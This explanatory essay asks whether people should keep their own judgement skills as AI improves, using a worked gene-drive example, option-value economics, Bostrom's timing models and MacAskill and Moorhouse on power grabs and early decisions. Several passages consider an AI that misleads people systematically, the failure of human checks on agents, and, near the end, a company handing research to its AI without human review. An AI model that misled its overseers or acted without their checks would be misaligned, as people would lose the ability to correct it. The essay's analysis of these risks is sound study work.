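# Whether humans should preserve their own cognitive skills when AI could later make decisions better

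## The question, and what human judgement would be kept for

AI systems may eventually make many important decisions better than people do. Should people then maintain their own reasoning and judgement, and how much speed or accuracy should they give up to do so? Automation researchers have worried since at least the 1980s that human operators' skills fade. In autumn 2026, the heads of several AI companies began arguing publicly about the wider question of who should decide.

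Suppose an island state has malaria, and its government must decide by next spring whether to release mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, an engineered stretch of DNA that spreads itself through a wild population. The release might end the disease. It might also wipe out an insect that the island's bats and fish eat, and nobody could undo the release once the mosquitoes had bred. The health ministry's ecologists disagree, but they all expect that within a few years AI systems will predict the outcome far better than they can. About two hundred people will die for each year the government waits.

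One disagreement would be about the value of waiting. Waiting has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Releasing the insects causes lock-in, an outcome that later people can't change. But waiting can cause lock-in too. If a neighbouring country releases its own mosquitoes next summer, the island will have made its choice by default, and some problems may be too urgent to postpone. Larger choices may be coming. *AI for epistemics*, an essay on how AI could help or harm the ways people form beliefs, predicts many "civilisational-level decisions" as the technology advances.

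Researchers also disagree about which skills fade when people use AI help, and by how much. If the ecologists spend three years letting AI systems do their modelling, they may no longer be able to tell a good model from a bad one when the better advice arrives.

If the ecologists and the AI system still disagree when the decision is due, the minister needs a reason to side with one of them. That is easier to find for a checkable decision, meaning one that someone can score against an outcome or an agreed answer soon enough to learn from it. A forecast of tomorrow's rain is checkable, but the gene drive decision hardly is, because the release happens once and its effects on the bats may take decades to show. The minister can use past scores to choose whose rain forecasts to trust, but they give much weaker guidance about the mosquitoes.

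### What people might lose

Cognitive offloading is using an outside aid to do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. It is very common and mostly harmless. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gives the example of setting a reminder instead of keeping an intention in mind, and *Brainrot* (2026) gives the example of the calculator, which makes adults more productive with little or no loss of ability. The calculator example assumes that these adults already know how to do the sums. *Designing Against Deskilling* therefore uses a separate term, "answer offloading", for handing over the very work that a task is meant to teach. An ecologist who has an AI system format her references loses no skill that the ministry needs, but she may lose one if she also has it choose which species belong in the model.

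Relying on a machine can cause deskilling, where people lose a skill because they no longer practise it, or never-skilling, where they fail to acquire it because the machine did the work from the start. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn of both in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and point out that taking over from a failed system requires knowledge that a beginner who relied on it may never have gained. Never-skilling is also harder to notice, because a recruit who never learned has no record of better work to compare with, as a deskilled ecologist does. Even deskilling may be noticed late. The researcher Sherson, in an article in Communications of the ACM, expects it to be "visible only in hindsight".

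Detecting either loss requires measuring independent performance, which is how well a person does a task without AI help. Results achieved with AI help are not enough, because *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) explains that a system may improve what person and machine achieve together while weakening what the person can do alone. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), large field studies of students tended to find better work while AI was available and worse work in closed-book exams. Surveys taken at a single moment are weaker evidence. They link heavy AI use with poorer critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that such a link does not establish a decline. People who find reasoning hard may turn to AI more often.

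Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. It differs from losing a skill, because an expert with all her skill intact can still over-rely on a machine when she is tired. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts are especially prone to over-reliance slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses AI to write code in an unfamiliar language. Accepting a machine's answer when it is the better one is not over-reliance, even if the person gave it little thought, but it might still contribute to deskilling.

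Particular skills also differ from basic capacities. Reading a chest scan and finding the flaw in an argument are skills. Both draw on attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and people use those capacities in nearly everything they do. A radiologist who stops reading scans may get worse at reading them while her attention stays the same. So evidence that a skill has faded does not show that minds in general are weakening, though public discussion easily confuses the two. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. That evidence alone cannot show whether those people's attention or memory has worsened or whether they have merely practised writing less. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. The scholar Ferdman, whose argument *Brainrot* summarises, asks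 for the protection of "core human capacities", by which he means epistemic, social, creative and volitional abilities that people cultivate by habit. These are closer to skills in the sense used here.

Some skills are broad enough to fall in between. The blog post *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy* lists three: framing the right problem, combining scattered facts into one causal picture, and sensing where a plausible answer will fail. One commenter on the post objected that present AI systems make so many mistakes that working with them gives people practice at the third skill. The reply was that this practice will disappear as the mistakes become rare.

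### Four jobs for human skill

Anyone who argues for preserving human skills has to explain what the skills are for. In the island's case, people might need them for four things: checking what the AI produces, standing in when it fails or someone withdraws it, deciding whether to trust an AI and which one, and deciding what is worth wanting.

Laws and product warnings usually give people the job of checking AI's work. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that offer chatbots tell users to verify important answers. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can currently do this. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task by itself, produces plans and intermediate actions faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for permission so often that its user stops looking closely at what he approves. Experienced programmers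 take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan. Long use of the system also wears down the abilities that checking requires. The case for human checking also depends on how accurate the person is compared with the AI. If the AI rarely errs and the ecologist often does, her corrections may add more mistakes than they remove.

Standing in requires more skill, because the person must be able to do the whole task. Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983, which is that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least ready when they have to take over. *Cognitive outsourcing and human skill atrophy* treats human expertise as a backup for power grids, financial markets and supply chains. One reply in the comments is that airline pilots keep up manual flying through training, so the loss of skill is avoidable. Another is that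 a truly general AI would have the skill to avert the crisis itself. The second reply works only while such an AI is available and sound. It does not help the island if the supplier has cut off access, or if the backup system has the same fault as the one that failed.

Deciding which AI to trust means judging a system and its makers rather than checking a single output. This decision matters most when the minister cannot follow the reasoning at all and must either rely on her own view or defer, which means adopting another's judgement in place of her own without checking the reasons. Deference can be sensible (most patients defer to their surgeons), but it needs support, such as a track record or an independent examiner. People are not naturally good at finding that support. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style or the mere presence of citations as signs of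 accuracy, and others in which users trusted flattering models more.

Independent examiners help, but outsiders must still decide how far to trust them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, saw internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed its staff. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. METR was measuring the speed of research, but an outsider who wanted to know whether Claude gives sound advice would face much the same problem.

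Deciding what is worth wanting is the least technical of the four. Even a perfect forecast of what the gene drive will do to the mosquitoes and the bats would not settle how much a species of bat is worth against two hundred lives a year. An AI system might give good advice on that too, but some people would still want citizens to decide, even if citizens decided worse.

An argument for keeping people in one of these jobs may not support keeping them in the others. Pilots train in simulators so that they can take over from the autopilot, but this doesn't mean passengers should learn to fly. If AI became so reliable that human checks added nothing, people would no longer need to check its work, but they would still need to be able to stand in for it as long as it might become unavailable. Even a proof that only citizens may settle a society's aims would not be a reason for anyone to keep reading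 chest scans.

The jobs also differ in how many people they need. A few thousand well-trained operators could probably stand in for a failed grid controller. Specialists might also do the checking, though at present everyone who uses an AI agent has to oversee it. A small group of examiners can test AI systems, but the public must then be able to judge the examiners. If democracies are to decide their own aims, most adults need to be able to weigh an argument. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, an essay on a February 2026 economic working paper by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, suggests another reason for wide participation. In their model, good decisions depend partly on a community's shared general knowledge, which capable AI may slowly erode. If that knowledge depends on many people learning, a small reserve of experts would not be enough to maintain it. *Epistemic erosion*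 asks what education is for once the economy no longer needs human thinking.

### How much AI decides now, and what may come

Delegation means letting another agent choose and act on one's behalf. A minister defers if she adopts the AI's recommendation without examining it, and delegates if she lets the system pick the date and the release sites. Handoff is far broader and means giving AI systems most high-stakes decisions, with people no longer reviewing each one. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, similarly distinguishes machines governing people from machines doing more of the work, analysis and deciding that people do now.

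In late 2026 people delegated a great deal of work to AI but had not generally handed decisions over to it. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is different from choosing what to build, however. In a report of 5 November, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Human researchers still controlled the process. On 20 November a mathematician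 at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had prepared with Claude. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of successful independent technical checks by 27 November, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it as solved.

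Forecasts of when AI will be broadly better than humans differ widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" probably in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and advises planning for slower progress as well. In September, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a range of several months to several years for the full automation of AI research, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*; by November he expected very rapid progress very soon. By contrast,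 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. However, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of past predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical prediction) most of all. These differences matter for the island, where waiting one year would lead to two hundred deaths and waiting ten years to two thousand. The forecasts also concern AI research and office work, so they do not show when a system will be worth trusting on mosquitoes and bats.

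### The main positions

Some would postpone irreversible choices until better AI can advise on them, while others think certain problems cannot wait. *Designing Against Deskilling* treats offloading as harmful only where it replaces the mental work that the task was meant to develop. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes the erosion of thinking as a form of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their role in human affairs. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design tools and working routines that keep overseers competent. *AI for epistemics* proposes using AI tools to improve people's own reasoning.

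*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that AI may take over specific tasks but that handing it government would be "a terrible idea" (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta say that people should keep their agency and refuse a "handover" of society. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warns in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* that competition could make people lose control of the economy without anyone choosing it. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that humans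 have a claim to stay in charge because they built civilisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the only stable alternative to a handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

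## The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

The island's minister can release the mosquitoes, refuse for good, or put the decision off. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation compares only releasing and refusing. She subtracts the expected costs of a release from its expected benefits and goes ahead if the result is positive. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this rule misleads when nobody can undo a project and people will later know more about its effects. In their example, developing wild land now gives up the chance to learn first that it was worth more as wilderness, and they counted that lost chance as a reduction in the net benefits of development. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, similarly found that a project can be worth postponing even when its expected value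 is positive.

Arrow and Fisher did not need to assume that anyone dislikes risk. Waiting helps even a minister who cares only about average results, because she can still cancel the release if she learns that it would do harm. Once she has released the mosquitoes, she can't recall them.

Firms often face the same kind of choice when they invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that a firm usually cannot recover money it has invested, but can often wait to invest until it knows more about prices and costs. In a 1994 book, he and Avinash Dixit treated such a project as a financial option, a right to buy something later with no obligation to do so. A firm that builds its factory today gives up the option, so the value of that option is part of the factory's cost.

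The two traditions measure the benefit of waiting differently, as Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* In simplified notation, where V stands for expected value:

Quasi-option value = V(wait and learn) − V(wait without learning)

Dixit and Pindyck's option value = max[V(act now), V(wait and learn)] − max[V(act now), V(never act)]

Quasi-option value, which grew out of Arrow and Fisher's work, is the value of new information to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is what a person gains by being able to postpone the choice. If that gain is positive, the person should wait. A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting, because the information may be useful but worth less than what the person loses by delaying.

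Waiting is worthwhile only if the choice is impossible or very hard to undo, information will arrive, and someone can use it. If the minister could undo a release, she might as well try it and change course. If no information is coming, she loses time and gains nothing by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about ignorance that nothing can resolve. The need for someone who can use the information gets less attention. In Traeger's model, for instance, the decision-maker simply learns the truth between the first period and the second. The economist Rasmusen comes closer to the problem by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether a policy is profitable makes flexibility valuable because a firm can drop a bad policy, whereas noise in the firm's cash flow is harmful because it makes it harder to learn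 when to drop one.

These results hold most clearly for all-or-nothing choices such as the release. When people can choose how much to do, irreversibility does not always favour doing less at first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours doing less in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### What a competent judge adds

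Suppose the release has a 60% chance of going well, for a gain of 10, and a 40% chance of going badly, for a loss of 12, in arbitrary units. Releasing now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so it is the right choice under the ordinary rule. If the minister waits, the gain and the loss both shrink by a fifth, to 8 and 9.6, because the effects start later and people live with them for less time. But she learns which case holds before she has to decide, perhaps from a long survey of what the island's bats eat.

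If she reads the signal correctly every time, she releases the mosquitoes only when the release will go well. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, four times the value of acting now (1.2). Without the signal, waiting would be worth 0.96. The quasi-option value is 4.8 − 0.96 = 3.84, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6.

Real surveys need interpreting, however. Let *a* be the probability that the person who reads the signal gets it right, whichever case holds. She then approves a good release with probability *a* and a bad one with probability 1 − *a*, so waiting is worth:

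0.6 × *a* × 8 − 0.4 × (1 − *a*) × 9.6 = 8.64*a* − 3.84

| How often the judge is right | Value of waiting | Compared with acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.80 | +3.60 |
| 80% | 3.07 | +1.87 |
| 70% | 2.21 | +1.01 |
| 60% | 1.34 | +0.14 |
| 50% | 0.48 | −0.72 |

If the judge's accuracy in reading the survey is below about 58%, it is better to act now. Below about 56%, a judge who waits would do better to release the mosquitoes however she reads the survey, but that yields only 0.96, which is still worse than acting now. The survey is equally informative in every row of the table and only the judge's accuracy changes, so part of the value of delay comes from the judge's competence.

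The gain from waiting also falls much faster than the skill does. If a judge's accuracy drops by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, her gain from waiting drops by more than nine-tenths, from 1.87 to 0.14. A government that postpones a decision and lets its experts' judgement fade in the meantime may therefore suffer the drawbacks of delay for almost no benefit.

### Keeping the skill when AI may do better

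The minister may expect to have a better reader than any ecologist by the time the survey is finished. Suppose an AI system will by then read such signals without error, and that it will be trustworthy with probability *q*. If it is trustworthy, she uses it, and her ecologists' skill makes no difference. If it isn't, she falls back on them. Their reading is worth 3.07 at 80% accuracy and 1.34 at 60%, so keeping their accuracy at 80% is worth about:

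1.73 × (1 − *q*)

If the AI has an even chance of being trustworthy (*q* = 0.5), this comes to 0.86, which is large compared with the 1.2 from acting now. At *q* = 0.9 it is only 0.17. If keeping the ministry's ecologists in practice costs 0.2, it is worth paying for until *q* reaches about 88%. These figures cover only one decision, though, and the ministry could use the same skill for many.

The calculation also partly supports relying on the AI. If the ecologists lost their skill entirely and the AI proved untrustworthy, the minister would have to release the mosquitoes blindly after the delay, which would be worth 0.96. Waiting would still be better than acting now if the AI had more than about a 6% chance of being trustworthy. Human skill makes waiting more valuable, but in this example that chance is enough to justify waiting without it.

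That conclusion generously assumes that everyone can tell without skill whether the AI is trustworthy. If this judgment also takes skill, the formula can badly understate the skill's value. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy AI misreads every signal, perhaps because somebody has tampered with it. A skilled ecologist judges the signal and the AI correctly 80% of the time each, and an unskilled one 60% of the time each. Both follow the AI when they judge it sound and otherwise use their own reading. The skilled ecologist is then right 80% of the time overall and the unskilled one 60%, exactly as if there were no AI. The skill is therefore worth the full 1.73, twice what the formula gives.

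The size of the formula's error depends on how an untrustworthy AI behaves. If it merely guesses, the unskilled ecologist does best by following it every time, and at even odds the advantage of skill drops back to 0.86. The extra value of skill comes mainly from the risk that AI could mislead people systematically, so a minister who fears only that her system may be useless has less reason to pay for experts who can examine it.

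The formula overstates the value of the skill if people can relearn it easily. A ministry would not give up 1.73 to preserve something it could rebuild for 0.3 once the AI had turned out badly. Relearning usually also takes time. If it took as long as the original wait and lost the ministry another fifth of the original payoffs, a decision at 80% accuracy would be worth 2.30 instead of 3.07. That is still better than deciding at once with 60% accuracy, so having kept the skill would save the ministry only 0.77, and the formula would become 0.77 × (1 − *q*). Easy relearning also requires someone who can still teach the skill. If the last ecologists who could build a population model have retired, their successors may have to work the method out again from papers or learn it from the AI they no longer trust.

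### The cost of delay

In the example, waiting a year loses a fifth of the payoffs, but a real delay might lose far more. Some of the highest estimates come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live around the stars of our galactic supercluster if humanity settled it. On his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives.

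He nevertheless concluded that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk that humanity never reaches them would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes part of this reasoning. It argues that people can greatly affect the long-term future in ways other than preventing existential catastrophes, so focusing only on preventing them could lead to harmful decisions.

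However, Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about people who already exist has a reason to favour speed, because those people will die of old age while others wait. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 with it because medicine had abolished ageing, an immediate launch raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%.

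That calculation allows only for launching now or never. When Bostrom adds the option to wait while the system becomes safer, the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe at the start and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after it (1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a wait of about 3.2 years, by which time the risk is just under 10%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is about 1.3 years. A long wait is best only when the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is neither very fast nor very slow.

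The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the support for rapid development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, replying to another critic on the forum LessWrong, said that he does not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. This limits how much the model's short delays prove, because the model gives no weight to future generations, who would justify far longer waits on Bostrom's own earlier reasoning.

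A competent judge is still needed when delay does a lot of damage. Losing skill shortens the time for which a society can sensibly put off a decision. In the example, a judge who is right 80% of the time should wait even if the delay destroys up to 69% of the payoffs, while one who is right 60% of the time should wait only if it destroys less than 29%. If each year of waiting destroyed another fifth of the original payoffs, the better judge could sensibly wait three years for the survey, and the worse one only one year.

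A wait may also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom lists ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people see no point in it and refuse a later one that would have helped. Research might move to less scrupulous countries. A short pause might harden into a permanent ban, or the people in charge might decide "not today" each time the date comes round. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which can hover for a while by burning less fuel but will crash when the fuel runs out. The island could be in the same position if it postponed the release year after year while the deaths continued. A decision to wait is easier to defend if the people making it set a date and state what information would settle the matter.

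### Learning by acting

The minister will get the bat survey whether or not she releases the mosquitoes, but other information comes only from going ahead. If releasing the mosquitoes were the only way to learn how they affect the bats, she would learn nothing about this by waiting. Waiting would then be worth 0.96 and acting now 1.2, so on these figures she should act now.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to develop superintelligent AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before a superintelligent system exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for its failures and use its abilities to help with their research. He therefore expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months after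 the system is ready, and then more slowly.

His proposal keeps the benefit of waiting by separating the step that produces information from the irreversible step. People can often do this on a smaller scale. Suppose the minister could first try the release on an offshore islet that holds a tenth of the total stakes, and that the trial produced the same signal as the survey. The islet would be worth 0.12 on average, and the remaining nine-tenths, decided later by a judge with 80% accuracy, would be worth 2.76. The total, 2.88, is far more than the value of acting everywhere at once. But a gene drive might spread beyond the islet, and some choices can't be tried on a small scale. Whether a decision about AI allows a trial, or can wait at all, depends on the case.

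A trial does not reduce the need for judgement either, because somebody still has to interpret the result. In this example, a trial beats a full release only if the judge is right more than about 58% of the time, the same threshold as for waiting. Bostrom finds something similar when he adds safety tests to his model. More dangerous systems are more likely to fail each test, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. He adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

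### Who will hold the option

The calculations so far assume that whoever makes the later decision wants what the present minister wants, but she may lose an election before the survey is finished. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* raises this problem for the argument that humanity should avoid extinction partly to keep its options open, since later generations could think further about whether civilisation ought to continue. The post argues that inhabitants of the worst futures would be the least able or willing to think carefully and coordinate. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from "indifferent or malicious agents", and such agents would choose worse than people now would.

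A malicious successor to the island's minister would weaken the case for waiting much more than an indifferent one. An indifferent successor would release the mosquitoes whatever the survey shows. With a judge who is otherwise right 80% of the time, waiting is still better than acting now unless the chance of such a successor is above about 89%. If the successor may instead want the harmful outcome, and would release the mosquitoes only if the release will go badly, a chance of about 27% is enough to make acting now better. Greater skill at reading surveys would not help, because this successor might already read them perfectly.

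A comment on the post points out that the objection applies only to one argument for preventing extinction, and that readers could easily mistake it for a refutation of option value in general. Lukas Gloor, whom the post also quotes, thinks people have overrated the argument but accepts that keeping options open has some value, because careful descendants would know more about the world and might find considerations that nobody has yet thought of. For an ordinary public decision over a few years, the minister usually has some idea who will inherit it, and she can limit what they may do. She could require a legislative vote before any release, or publish the survey so that a successor can't quietly ignore it.

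She can also influence how well the later decision-makers judge. In 2013, Bostrom argued that people who are deeply unsure what their ultimate aims should be have reason to preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable. He wrote that humanity needs, among other things, sounder judgement and uncorrupted values to do this. If the island postpones its choice until AI can advise on it, and by then nobody can assess the advice, whoever built the AI will control much of the choice.

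## Which decisions can be left until better AI exists

The minister's reasons for waiting might seem to apply to many decisions besides the one about mosquitoes. A superintelligent adviser might also do better than people at writing rules for autonomous weapons, dividing up resources in space, or deciding what rights a digital mind should have. Many people who expect such advisers think the only problem we have to solve first is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

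*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) responds to the argument that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for now. According to this argument, many of the other problems will arise only after superintelligence exists. If the superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and a treaty on asteroid mining, for example, will be useless. If it is aligned, people can ask it to write the treaty, so they don't need to prepare one in advance.

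This conclusion holds however likely alignment is, so the argument appeals to people who disagree about the odds. But it assumes that the other problems can be postponed, that people will still be able to solve them later, and that whoever controls the aligned system will want to solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some kinds of work can be left until better AI exists. If AI is about to greatly speed up drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand will make little difference once it does, because AI will find far more drugs than she can. Her work may still matter a great deal to patients who fall ill before then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technologies that could reshape what people want, because both will probably come late. But they think at least a few people should become experts in these fields, since the technologies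 could affect other problems.

### Problems that come early and chances that disappear

The paper's title refers to a period when AI does most research and progress speeds up enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Some problems may arise during this period before any AI can manage them. For example, AI that can distort public debate might come before AI that can help govern such systems.

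A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. People could not then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI seizing power by itself, since a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power. This is their strongest example against postponing decisions, because an AI could be perfectly aligned with its owners and still not help anyone else.

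Some decisions can wait for better AI only if people act early to keep them open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or unless there is wide approval. Superintelligent advisers could then help humanity decide how to govern other star systems before anyone had claimed them. If countries waited for those advisers before making the agreement, the first probes might already have left.

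Other chances disappear because early rules tend to last. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. However, bad rules can last as long as good ones, which is a reason to have competent people write them. The durability of early rules is a reason to hurry only if the alternative is worse than a mediocre rule.

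Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose the United States and China both want to build superintelligence first. Each could promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a government would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

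Whether a government prefers the guarantee to the gamble depends on how much it values each extra share. If value rises with the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.20, on a scale where total control is worth 1. A government that valued every share equally would be indifferent, and one that cared mainly about dominating its rival might prefer to gamble. A government also has less reason to sign if it is confident of winning.

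Even a willing signatory would have to be sure that the winner would keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such a promise credible is very challenging, and suggest that AI could help. But the tools for enforcing a bargain may not exist until one side knows that it no longer needs the bargain.

They see a similar opportunity within countries. Today almost everyone in the United States might agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions. Such an agreement is easier to enforce than one between rival states because courts and legislatures already exist, although a group with enough power might ignore them.

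### Leaders will decide with what they have already learned

New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that training people also takes years. If humans are still in control once superintelligence exists, they will make very important decisions, based partly on what they already know and believe. Their ability to keep up may depend on having learned the necessary background beforehand.

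To show how hard it might be to catch up, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course. Technology may speed up tenfold, but people don't think or learn any faster, so in effect they face the same century of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

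At that pace, a four-year course would span forty years of ordinary technological progress. Someone who enrolled when the acceleration began would graduate after many of the most important decisions had been made. Replacing leaders is also slow, because political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, and finding a successor can take months or longer. Many of the leaders in place when the acceleration starts will therefore still be there during the most important choices, and they will rely largely on what they learned before it started.

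AI tutors will probably make learning faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves recommend tutors that keep politicians well informed. But even if a tutor halved the length of the four-year course, the course would still span progress that would normally take twenty years. A minister already dealing with several emergencies would also have to find time for the lessons.

A stronger reply is that leaders already decide many things they don't understand by asking people who do. A health minister can rely on advisers to model a mosquito population, but she needs to choose good advisers and listen to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials often choose advisers for loyalty, ideology or personal connections. An official who does this might choose an AI adviser that agrees with her, and superintelligent advice would then make little difference even though it was available.

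It is also hard to know what future leaders should study. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even someone who tried hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges and ideas. A minister in 1925 could not have studied nuclear strategy, but she could have practised questioning experts who disagreed or making decisions under time pressure. This uncertainty is a reason to prioritise general skills of judgement over detailed knowledge of any one problem.

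The time lag is a reason for people to learn skills early and to keep up those they couldn't relearn in time in a crisis. This reasoning doesn't show that people should stay in charge, because it assumes that they will.

### The case for getting there faster

Anyone who plans to leave decisions to better AI has a reason to want that AI soon. It would also have large benefits apart from its advice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay would mean that other families lose people in the same way.

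MacAskill and Moorhouse also want some kinds of AI to arrive faster. If work today brought a useful capability forward by even a few months, the capability might arrive before the problem it was needed for. Researchers could collect good data in a neglected field, and governments could remove rules that stop civil servants from using the best models. These steps would make useful AI advice available sooner without necessarily making AI more powerful overall.

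They even suggest that starting the acceleration sooner could make it less abrupt. If researchers improve AI algorithms now, fewer improvements will remain for AI to make in a sudden rush later, and people will have longer to adjust. That works only if early progress uses up later gains. If it also leads to more investment and computer chips, the rush might come sooner and be just as fast.

A more radical argument for speed, which draws on the work of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that an AI company might reduce the total danger by handing most research and strategy to its AI systems early, without waiting for people to check their work. In this scenario, the company has broadly good intentions and leads its competitors by one to twelve months, but a reckless rival may be three months from a runaway in which its AI improves its own software faster and faster.

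To deal with that threat, the company must build extremely powerful AI itself. Doing so safely might require breakthroughs in machine learning and philosophy that would ordinarily take 25 to 125 years. To make them in three months, the company would have to work 100 to 500 times faster than normal.

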